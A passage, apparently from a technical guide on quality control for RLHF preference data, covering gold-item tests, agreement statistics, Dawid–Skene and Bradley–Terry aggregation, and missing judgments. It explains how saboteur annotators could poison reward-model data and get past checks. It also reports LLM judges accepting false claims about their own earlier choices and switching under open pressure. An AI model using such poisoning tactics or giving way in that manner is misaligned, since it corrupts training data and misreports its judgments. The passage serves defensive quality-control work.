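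Someone who lies about a single subject is much harder to catch. In a dataset where 1% of pairs concern doses of medicine, 20 randomly chosen gold items have an 82% chance of including none about doses. In that case, a saboteur who lies only about doses passes as easily as an honest annotator. With 100 gold items, the chance of including none is still 37%, and one or two extra errors in 100 would not stand out. A team can instead run a separate test for each sensitive subject. With 10 gold items about doses and a pass mark of 5, someone who reverses every answer about doses passes only 3.3% of the time. However, the team has to guess which subject an attacker will choose, and that subject may be as narrow as a single drug.

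Annotators can also learn which items are gold. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* warns that when a large batch contains only a few gold items, workers can work together to identify them and take care only with those. An annotator who knows 10 of the 20 gold answers and clicks randomly on the other 10 needs to get only 2 of those right, and passes 99% of the time.

Poor security could leak the answers too. In 2025 the news site Business Insider found confidential Scale AI project files for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing. A test would be worthless if its gold answers were in such a file. If annotators' scores on gold items rise while their agreement on ordinary pairs stays the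 same, the answers may have leaked. Replacing the items regularly limits the damage.

Gold answers are sometimes wrong. For example, the reward model or generalist that set the gold answer may have missed a dangerous dose in a fluent response, so a pharmacist who rejects the response is marked wrong. With a pass mark of 12 out of 20, a competent annotator can still pass despite a few bad gold answers. But the Prolific experiment paid a bonus only to people who got every gold item right, and under that rule every competent expert would lose the bonus if one gold answer were wrong. Teams should recheck any gold item that their best annotators keep missing, and let annotators challenge the answer.

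### Repeated items, timing and review

Showing an annotator the same pair twice avoids the need for a gold answer. In the model that Liu and Wang's team used,

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of pairs the annotator reads attentively and δ is the share of those on which even an attentive annotator is effectively guessing. If δ is 0.2, someone who is always attentive repeats their answer 90% of the time, someone attentive half of the time does so 70% of the time, and a random clicker 50%. The comparison is only with the annotator's own answers, so it does not penalise people with unusual tastes. In practice δ may be larger than 0.2, judging by how often people in PRISM gave conflicting scores to similar prompts.

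The second showing should reverse the display order. People who always click on the left will then contradict themselves every time, and so will some chatbots, because of their position bias. This check won't catch a saboteur who gives the opposite of their true preference every time, because their answers are consistent.

The threshold for flagging an answer as suspiciously fast should depend on the length of the two responses being compared. At 240 words a minute, for example, reading two 300-word responses takes two and a half minutes. A slow answer is only weak evidence of careful reading, since an annotator can leave the page open without reading it.

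Many projects also pay some workers to review others' work. Reviewers can judge whether an explanation fits the responses, which a count of correct answers can't measure. Reviewers can be careless too, so the team needs to hide some gold items in their work.

### Annotators who use AI

Reviewers now spend much of their effort catching annotators who give the work to a chatbot. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. OpenAI wants a human opinion at each step, but a chatbot can imitate it.

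Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for the investigation into dismissals. Two said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One of the three admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which replied that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

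An internal document tells reviewers on these projects not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The clues include repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. Scale AI's guidance for its Google project, by contrast, recommended a detector called ZeroGPT, according to Inc. OpenAI's contractors have the better policy, because even a detector with a low false-alarm rate would wrongly flag many honest people in a workforce of ten thousand, and annotators can run their text through the same detector before submitting it.

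Academic researchers also receive AI-written answers from crowd workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work (28 researchers each), and 14 researchers had noticed very similar answers from different workers. Only 5 had used a detector. Researchers with over five years' experience reported AI use more often (60%), so less experienced ones may have missed it.

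Of those 44 researchers, 31 had taken precautions. The most common were warnings (21) and attention checks (19), and 10 had disabled copying and pasting. Such barriers make cheating less convenient, but a worker can still photograph the screen.

AI use is even harder to detect in preference data, because a click has no writing style and a chatbot can write any explanation the team requires. An experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) suggests that timing and gold items do not help much either. The researchers asked 410 crowd workers to label conversation excerpts by theme and openly showed some of them a language model's suggestions. On the main dataset, workers with suggestions averaged 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those without, though part of the extra time probably went on a question about how useful the suggestions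 were.

People who saw the language model's suggestions adopted many of them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Yet they failed comprehension questions about the task no more often than people without suggestions. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to grade the language model, its score rose. Hidden AI use in a preference dataset could likewise make a reward model look better than it is.

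A more promising check would use gold items that chatbots get wrong. If popular chatbots prefer the worse response in 20 pairs where experts agree on the better one, an annotator who copies a chatbot will score close to zero. The team would need to test new chatbots regularly and replace any pairs they get right. Gold items chosen for a reward model's certainty are less useful for detecting AI use, because a chatbot will probably get them right too.

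### Payment and bonuses

Catching bad work is expensive, so companies also try to encourage good work through pay. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) offered 1,000 people $0.50 each to look for 20 spelling mistakes in an article. Offering a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that others found raised the average number found by 1.3. Promising everyone an extra $1 regardless of performance raised it by the same amount but cost more. Among people offered no bonus, those who knew that finding a single mistake would guarantee payment found 1.5 fewer than those who didn't, so the ordinary risk of rejection already works as an incentive.

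In further experiments, small bonuses had little or no effect, and bonuses improved work only on tasks where people who spent longer did better. A team can run a pilot to check whether this is true of its task before offering a bonus. It is probably true of checking a program for errors, but may not be true of choosing the more moving of two poems.

Clear instructions can improve accuracy more than a bonus does. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, gave 307 people an image-labelling task with precise rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. Accuracy was 14% higher with precise rules than with the vague standard. A £3 bonus for accuracy, on top of £4.50 in pay, added only 3%. Annotators with precise rules and the bonus did best but took 32% longer than the fastest group.

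Neither of those experiments used preference pairs. The Prolific experiment did, but it offered both groups a bonus for answering gold items correctly, so it can't show whether the bonus improved the labels. A bonus for matching gold answers may also lead annotators to report the preference they think the company wants instead of their own. Bonuses should therefore depend only on gold items with a factual answer, such as whether a program runs.

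The form of the bonus also matters, at least in theory. If annotators know the pass mark, they can relax until they only just reach it, so adding gold items helps less than the table above suggests. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus and n gold items, and in proportion to 1/n with a bonus that grows with each correct answer. Going from 25 to 100 gold items would cut the loss to about 42% of its former size with the pass-or-fail bonus and to 25% with the bonus that grows. The Prolific researchers point out, however, that a pass mark gives the company closer control over how careful annotators are.

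### Removal and the right of appeal

In the survey of researchers, 17 of the 44 who had noticed AI use rejected the submissions, 17 blocked the workers and 7 withheld payment. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that this punishes people on unreliable evidence. Business Insider found Scale AI spreadsheets that marked named contractors as "cheating" and listed others who had been "mistakenly banned". Memos on the Google project also called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt and Kenya. Such a rule excludes honest annotators along with spammers and removes their countries' preferences from the data.

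Letting annotators appeal conflicts with keeping detection methods secret. The document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to say why they suspect AI use, since people could then hide it better. But annotators can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. A reasonable compromise is to show them the disputed labels and the general charge, such as suspected AI use, but not how it was detected. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. If the charge is carelessness, 40 new gold items make a good retest, since over 99% of annotators who are 80% accurate would pass, compared with only 4% of random clickers.

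While the appeal is open, the team should stop sending the person new pairs and set their labels aside without deleting them. If the team removes the person, it has to decide which of their old labels to keep. Someone caught using a chatbot in May might have worked honestly in March, so the team can have others judge a sample of the person's pairs from each week to find when the problem began. For suspected sabotage, the sample should cover each subject separately. Statistical estimates of each annotator's reliability, explained in the next section, can narrow the search.

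## Telling disagreement from error and weighting annotators

When careful annotators disagree about a pair, the team has to find out whether one of them made a mistake or they want different things from a response.

### Agreement statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Ben prefers Response 1 | Ben prefers Response 2 |
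|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers Response 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Ana prefers Response 2 | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 75 pairs, or 75%. Two people clicking at random would agree on about half, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana picks Response 1 on 50% of pairs and Ben on 55%. By chance they would both pick Response 1 on 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of pairs and both pick Response 2 on 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5%, so chance agreement is 50%. They agree on 75% of pairs, which gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

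Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For Ana and Ben it is also about 0.5. It is more useful than kappa for most preference data because it works with any number of annotators, allows for missing judgments, and can treat scores of −3 and 3 as further apart than −3 and −2. However, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random error.

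Chance agreement, and therefore kappa, depends on how the team records the same judgments. Suppose Model X is so much better than Model Y that each annotator independently has a 95% chance of preferring X's response on every pair. Two annotators then agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pairs. If the team records which model won, chance agreement is also 90.5% and kappa is 0. If the team records whether Response 1 or Response 2 won, and a coin toss decided which model supplied Response 1, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81.

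This "kappa paradox" arises whenever one answer dominates. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted test questions into two categories. In one language, all three agreed on 84% of the questions, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was only 0.25. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that stays closer to percentage agreement when one answer dominates, was 0.88. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more statistics and warn against comparing kappa values between studies.

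Even without the paradox, a low value has several possible causes. If the order of responses is random, and annotators are right with probability p and err independently, then

κ = (2p − 1)²

Kappa is only 0.16 when annotators are each right 70% of the time, and it is also 0.16 when every annotator is perfectly attentive but people's tastes split 70 to 30 on every pair. In both cases, one person's judgment poorly predicts another's. More annotators would help in the first case, since a majority of 25 would be right about 98% of the time, but in the second case there is no error to remove.

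The team should calculate agreement before cleaning the answers. *Gold vs. Translation* did so, whereas HelpSteer3's high kappa comes from the cleaned data.

### Repeat judgments by the same person

If the same person judges a pair twice and gives different answers, disagreement between people can't be the cause. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called a response "much better" (73.9%) than "slightly better" (58.6%). With so few comparisons, chance could explain that gap, but the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments.

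If annotators choose their usual favourite 80% of the time, we would expect them to repeat their own answers on 68% of pairs, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two annotators with the same favourites would also agree on 68% of pairs. A team that finds a 68% rate for both repeated answers and agreement between annotators therefore has no evidence that annotators hold different views. If annotators repeat their own answers 95% of the time but agree with one another only 68% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from differences between them.

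The second pattern appears in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was low, with an alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity. Yet when the same people rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Similarity ratings may be more stable than preferences, but these results show that annotators can disagree with each other even when each one's judgments are steady.

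A stable difference between annotators may still come from the wording of the question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each will apply their own reading consistently. To find such differences, the team can interview a few annotators about how they reached their answers, or ask about the two qualities separately.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

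Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether recorded judgments are preferences at all before combining them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | What the annotator does | What can reveal it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having an opinion | Different answers when the same item returns | Drop it or reduce its weight |
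| Constructed preference | Forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers when the wording changes | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read the response | Illogical ratings, or answers that depend on display order | Fix the page or screen the annotator |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude | Similar answers across all these tests | Train on it |

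In PRISM, the first of their two datasets, they found 44 cases where one person had scored identical replies from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. For example, one person scored a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive. The classification depends on the researchers' reading of each case. The 44 cases include only conflicting scores, so the proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole.

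The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0. But the average ratings of those two requests also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. The higher-rated version mentions "ignoring alarms", so some people may have reasonably seen it as more dangerous.

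The most striking result concerns filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each person an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as child harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the person's ratings were grouped at random

They then simulated panels of five annotators, calling a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when the panels contained only the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 changed when they contained only the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to add these two comparisons, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%. Filtering out the less consistent half would by itself change 11.3% of verdicts. Verdicts also change more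 easily in PluriHarms than in most datasets, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

This filter probably removes more than noise. The ratio compares ratings of different prompts on one theme, which can differ greatly in harmfulness. For example, annotators might rate one mild and one severe prompt about abuse, and one of each about finance. Someone who rates both abuse prompts 90 and both finance prompts 10 has a ratio of 0 and looks perfectly consistent. Someone who rates both mild prompts 10 and both severe prompts 90 has a ratio above 1 and looks erratic, although they are the one paying attention to each prompt's content.

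The filter also removes one side of opinion more than the other. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average, so dropping the rest makes the panel stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency, but it could equally mean that people who judge by theme tend to be strict. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't exclude a particular demographic group. It could still exclude people who share an outlook but differ in age, education or income. In Li and colleagues' analysis, traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, and adding combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%.

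True repeats would help distinguish disagreement from error. If lenient annotators give the same prompts the same low ratings a month later, they hold a stable view, and removing them changes whose views the dataset represents. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, and at least 15 to 20 in all, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats identify only severe problems, because the margin of error around a consistency of 80% is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

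Whether a team should filter annotators by agreement depends on why it asked them. A persistent dissenter is making errors if the team wants annotators to apply the designers' own standards, but is providing useful data if the team wants to learn what users or the public think. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* cites Anthropic's 2022 work on helpfulness and harmlessness, which mostly let crowd workers interpret the two terms for themselves. Anthropic banned a few workers whose work was very poor but did not filter workers by agreement, hoping that a larger and more varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one.

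### Swapped choices

For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific to compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses each. After half of the choices, Wu showed them a single response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. Four times per person, Wu swapped in the response they had rejected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

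In one case, someone chose a response explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer himself as a planet, and they praised it as specific and accurate.

That case is not typical, however. Wu compared each explanation with both responses:

| Explanation after a swap | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
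| Said that this was not the response they chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either response | 71 | 35.5% |

More people defended their original choice than adopted the swapped one, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of preferences were empty. Some people may have written their reason from memory without rereading the page. Nine didn't object during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also showed only one response, whereas many annotation tools keep both on screen. Nobody repeated a choice, so the experiment can't show how stable the choices were.

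The swaps changed what people saw but not the labels in the dataset. Their clearest practical lesson is that annotators are unlikely to notice if faulty software records the wrong response, so a team should test its software with known answers instead of relying on complaints.

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges on 200 pairs. Each model first chose a response and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the other response and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the mistake in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. When the first answer gave only a choice, four models became significantly more likely to accept the mistake. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models corrected the mistake nearly every time in both versions.

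Open pressure changed models' choices far more often than calm misattribution did. When the experimenter described a model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. All 15 models are well behind today's best, so the exact rates may not hold for current judges. But developers can easily guard against such pressure by asking an LLM judge about each pair in a fresh conversation that contains no hint of anyone else's opinion.

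### The Dawid–Skene model

A team that collects several judgments of each pair has to combine them. A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method instead estimates how reliable each annotator is, without needing any correct answers in advance.

The model assumes that each pair has a true label that nobody observes. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use three labels for preference data: A is better, B is better, or a tie. An annotator who is reluctant to commit might have this matrix:

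| True label | Answers "A" | Answers "tie" | Answers "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Tie | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| B is better | 5% | 35% | 60% |

When this annotator chooses A, that is strong evidence that A is better, because they are 12 times as likely to choose A when A is better as when B is. Their "tie" answers don't indicate which response is better.

The method estimates the labels and the matrices together:

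1. Guess the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's confusion matrix by comparing their answers with the guessed labels.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label for every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability of a true label t is proportional to

(share of pairs with true label t) × (product, over the annotators of this pair, of the chance that each gives their answer when the true label is t)

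Suppose Carla is right 90% of the time, and Dev and Emma are each right 60% of the time. Carla prefers response A, the other two prefer B, and before the vote each response was equally likely to be better. Then

- if A is better, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- if B is better, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability that A is better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. Carla outweighs the majority.

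With only two possible labels, and annotators who are equally accurate for both, the method is a weighted vote. Someone who is right with probability p has the weight log(p / (1 − p)):

| How often the annotator is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 10% | −2.20 |

It would take six annotators like Dev to outvote Carla. An annotator who clicks at random has no effect. One who is right only 10% of the time gets a negative weight, because their vote for B is good evidence for A. The model can therefore learn as much from a saboteur who reverses every answer as from an honest expert.

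It may seem impossible to learn that Carla is right 90% of the time without knowing any answers, but the pattern of agreement contains this information. If the three annotators err independently, then out of 100 pairs they will on average all agree on 34, Carla will disagree with the other two on 18, and Dev and Emma will each be the odd one out on 24. So Carla agrees with Dev on 58 pairs and with Emma on 58, while Dev and Emma agree with each other on 52. For each annotator, let a = 2p − 1. For any two annotators,

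a₁ × a₂ = 2 × (agreement between them) − 1

This gives 0.16 for Carla and Dev, 0.16 for Carla and Emma, and 0.04 for Dev and Emma. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives Carla's a² = 0.64, so a = 0.8 and p = 90%. The same equations give p = 60% for both Dev and Emma.

The step-by-step method reaches this answer gradually. It starts by comparing each person with the majority, which suggests accuracies of 82%, 76% and 76%. When Carla disagrees with the others, the method at first gives her only a 31% chance of being right, and it doesn't rate her as more likely to be right than them until about the sixth round.

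### Where the model fails

The example uses average counts, and real counts vary. The value of 0.04 for Dev and Emma has a standard error of about 0.1 with 100 shared pairs, so it could easily come out negative. With 10,000 shared pairs, the standard error is still 0.01. More accurate annotators and larger groups need less overlap, but a few judgments aren't enough to estimate anyone's reliability. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, Huang and colleagues found that some annotators had very low reliability scores, and they attributed most of these scores to small numbers of labels. It would be a mistake to remove those annotators for poor work.

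Step 3 multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, which assumes they err independently. Suppose Dev and Emma both copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, while Carla works alone and is right 90% of the time. Dev and Emma always agree, and Carla agrees with them on 66% of pairs. The model estimates their accuracy at 100% and Carla's at 66%. Before fitting the model, the team should look for annotators who give the same wrong answers to gold items, and count each such group as one vote.

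A dishonest majority can reverse the result. In the calculation above, a² = 0.64 has a second solution, a = −0.8. The counts fit equally well if Carla is right 10% of the time and Dev and Emma are each right 40% of the time, with every true label reversed. Starting from the majority vote leads the method to the first solution, which is correct only if the majority is usually right. Checking Carla's answers on a few gold items can show which solution is correct.

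An annotator can also build a good reputation and exploit it. Someone who answers 990 pairs with 90% accuracy and lies about another 10 on medicine doses is still 89% accurate overall. That gives them a weight of about 2.1, enough to outvote an honest colleague who is right 80% of the time. Estimating accuracy separately for each sensitive subject would reveal the lies, but only if other people judged enough of the same pairs.

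Assuming that each pair has a true label causes the most trouble when the choice is a matter of taste. Suppose a fifth of the pairs differ mainly in length, and 30% of annotators prefer long responses. Annotators follow their own taste on those pairs 90% of the time and are right about the other pairs equally often. If the model treats the majority's taste as the truth, it will estimate that the minority is right only 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time. Their weight falls from 2.20 to 1.05 on every pair, including pairs about code or arithmetic, where they are as accurate as everyone else. If all the pairs differed mainly in length, their weight would be negative, and the model would count each of their votes as a vote for the response they rejected.

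For such questions, combining judgments is more like holding an election than measuring something, and different voting rules can elect different winners. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), the usual training objectives often amount to the Borda count, even when the designers didn't mean to choose a voting rule. Under this rule, a response earns a point each time someone ranks it above another response. Suppose 55 of 100 people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B, but A gets 110 points and B gets 145. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair would also score B highest. Estimating annotators' reliability can't settle which response should win, so the team has to choose a rule or keep the votes of different groups separate.

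### Annotator-weighted Bradley–Terry models

Dawid–Skene treats every pair as equally hard, but even good annotators are more likely to differ on close pairs. The CrowdBT model, published in 2013, adds a reliability for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. If annotator k has reliability η, between 0 and 1, then

P(k prefers A to B) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

An annotator with an η of 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, one with an η of 0.5 clicks at random, and one with an η of 0 reverses every preference. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) also tests a different approach, which gives each annotator a precision, γ. In the Bradley–Terry version, γ multiplies the gap between the two scores. When γ is near 0, the annotator's choices are close to random, and the model gives their comparisons little weight.

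The parameter η suits lapses of attention and deliberate flips, while γ suits annotators who can't see fine differences. For a score gap of 1, an annotator with an η of 0.9 picks the higher-scoring response 68% of the time, and one with a γ of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. For a gap of 4, the figures are 89% and 88%. As the gap grows further, the second annotator becomes almost perfect, but the first never gets above 90%, because one answer in ten is reversed however obvious the pair.

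These models need many comparisons of the same items. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains that, when comparisons are sparse, CrowdBT's designers suggest adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. This stops an item with a single win from getting an infinite score. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates item scores and rater quality together in a Bayesian model, which should also prevent extreme conclusions about raters who have made only a few comparisons.

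In most preference datasets, each response appears in only one pair, so CrowdBT has to estimate its score from a few votes. CrowdBT is better suited to ranking a fixed set of chatbots or responses that annotators compare repeatedly. For ordinary preference pairs, the reward model can supply the scores, and training can estimate each annotator's η at the same time. The estimate of an annotator's reliability can then depend partly on how other people judged similar pairs. But if the reward model has learned a bias towards long responses, annotators who share that bias will also get a higher η.

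Annotator parameters can represent differences between experts rather than annotator quality. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) introduces a dataset of mental healthcare decisions labelled by clinicians. It fits a Bradley–Terry model with parameters for each annotator to smooth the labels while preserving these differences. This is better than treating the parameters as measures of quality when the differences may be legitimate.

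### Reliability-aware training

Huang and colleagues applied these ideas to the training of language models in July 2026. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first runs Dawid–Skene and discards every pair whose most likely label is a tie. It then scores each annotator by averaging the diagonal of their confusion matrix, and gives pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree about them:

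weight = ½ × (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

Here s is 1 minus the entropy of the reliability-weighted votes for A and B, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The parameter λ controls how sharply the weights differ. With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51, so disputed pairs still have substantial influence.

The diagonal average is a crude measure. The cautious annotator in the matrix above scores 67%, although they pick the worse response only 5% of the time when one is better.

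Huang and colleagues trained two small language models with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, with and without RGPO. The table gives the models' win rates against a fixed GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, as judged by an LLM and corrected for response length. Before this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 30.28% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.12%.

| Data and training method | Llama without → with RGPO | Qwen without → with RGPO |
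|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.55 → 38.30 | 50.82 → 51.95 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45 → 63.29 | 73.09 → 80.05 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.04 → 42.94 | 54.56 → 55.82 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.78 → 31.82 | 44.34 → 46.42 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62 → 40.32 | 31.01 → 38.46 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.72 → 38.78 | 47.56 → 48.19 |

RGPO raised the win rate in all 12 comparisons, and eight of the gains were statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder prompts, it helped in ten of 12. But every Qwen model trained on HelpSteer2 scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than before training, even with RGPO, so in those cases RGPO only reduced the harm from training.

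Most of RGPO's benefit seems to come from choosing labels and dropping pairs. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, Dawid–Skene without the agreement weights raised the win rate from 35.55% to 37.48%, while the weights without Dawid–Skene raised it only to 35.77%. Dawid–Skene also increased the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Part of the gain may therefore come from leaving out hard pairs, which a simpler rule could also do. Dropping the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence gave a win rate of 36.08%, compared with 38.30% for RGPO. A closer test of the reliability estimates would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, but choose them by vote margin alone.

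The HelpSteer2 results provide little evidence about individual reliability, because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated the first judgment in every record as one person's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. These six assumed annotators differed in how they scored responses, but each may combine the judgments of many people.

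## Handling missing judgments

Methods for combining votes use only the votes that annotators cast. If people skip pairs they find hard, or stop rating when they lose patience, the votes they do cast are a biased sample, and better estimates of each annotator's reliability won't correct that bias.

### What can be missing

| Gap | What may lie behind it | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A pair nobody saw | The budget, or the team's rule for choosing pairs | The chance the pair had of being chosen |
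| A pair an annotator skipped | Length, difficulty, upsetting content | The skip, as an answer in its own right |
| An "unsure" | No opinion, or too little knowledge | The "unsure", separate from ties |
| A user who gave no rating | Satisfaction, indifference, haste | The number of unrated responses |
| An annotator who quit | Low pay, fatigue, dislike of the material | Earlier answers and the last pair they opened |
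| A lost provenance field | A software fault or a careless export | A mark that the value is unknown |

Skips, "unsure" answers and annotator departures are informative even though they don't show which response is better. A cluster of them on one subject suggests that the team needs different annotators or clearer prompts for that subject. Forcing annotators to choose would replace missing judgments with noise.

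Provenance fields do not record preferences, but losing one can make other gaps in the data impossible to repair. For example, without a log of which pairs were offered to annotators, nobody can tell whether annotators declined a pair or never saw it.

A draw is a judgment, but many analysts discard it as if it were missing. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three Chatbot Arena datasets in which 30–40% of comparisons ended in a draw. Rating systems usually move the two chatbots' scores closer together after a draw. Skipping those updates made Bradley–Terry scores slightly better at predicting later results, including draws, with an average relative gain of 1.1%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

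Ties were over a third more likely on prompts that a language model rated as very easy or highly objective, but they hardly depended on how close the two chatbots' scores were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, however, found more ties between closely matched models, so the meaning of a tie is still in dispute. A team that only wants to rank chatbots can try leaving ties out of the score updates, but one that reports how often people prefer one response has to count them.

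### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance of getting an answer. Let R be 1 if the team has a judgment and 0 if it doesn't, let X be everything the team has recorded about the response pair and the annotator, and let Y be the annotator's preference.

| Kind | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The chance that R = 1 depends on neither X nor Y | A server fault destroys a random tenth of the answers |
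| Missing at random | The chance depends on X but, once X is known, not on Y | Annotators skip long responses, whichever one they prefer |
| Missing not at random | The chance depends on Y even when X is known | People who prefer a crude joke to a polite one skip the pair out of embarrassment |

When answers are missing completely at random, the team loses only precision. "Missing at random" is a confusing name, because it allows answer rates to differ widely between groups of pairs as long as recorded facts explain the difference. This condition holds by design when the team samples pairs with known probabilities and gets an answer for every sampled pair. Otherwise the team has to assume it and can't confirm it from the dataset, because a test would require the missing preferences.

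### Connected comparison graphs

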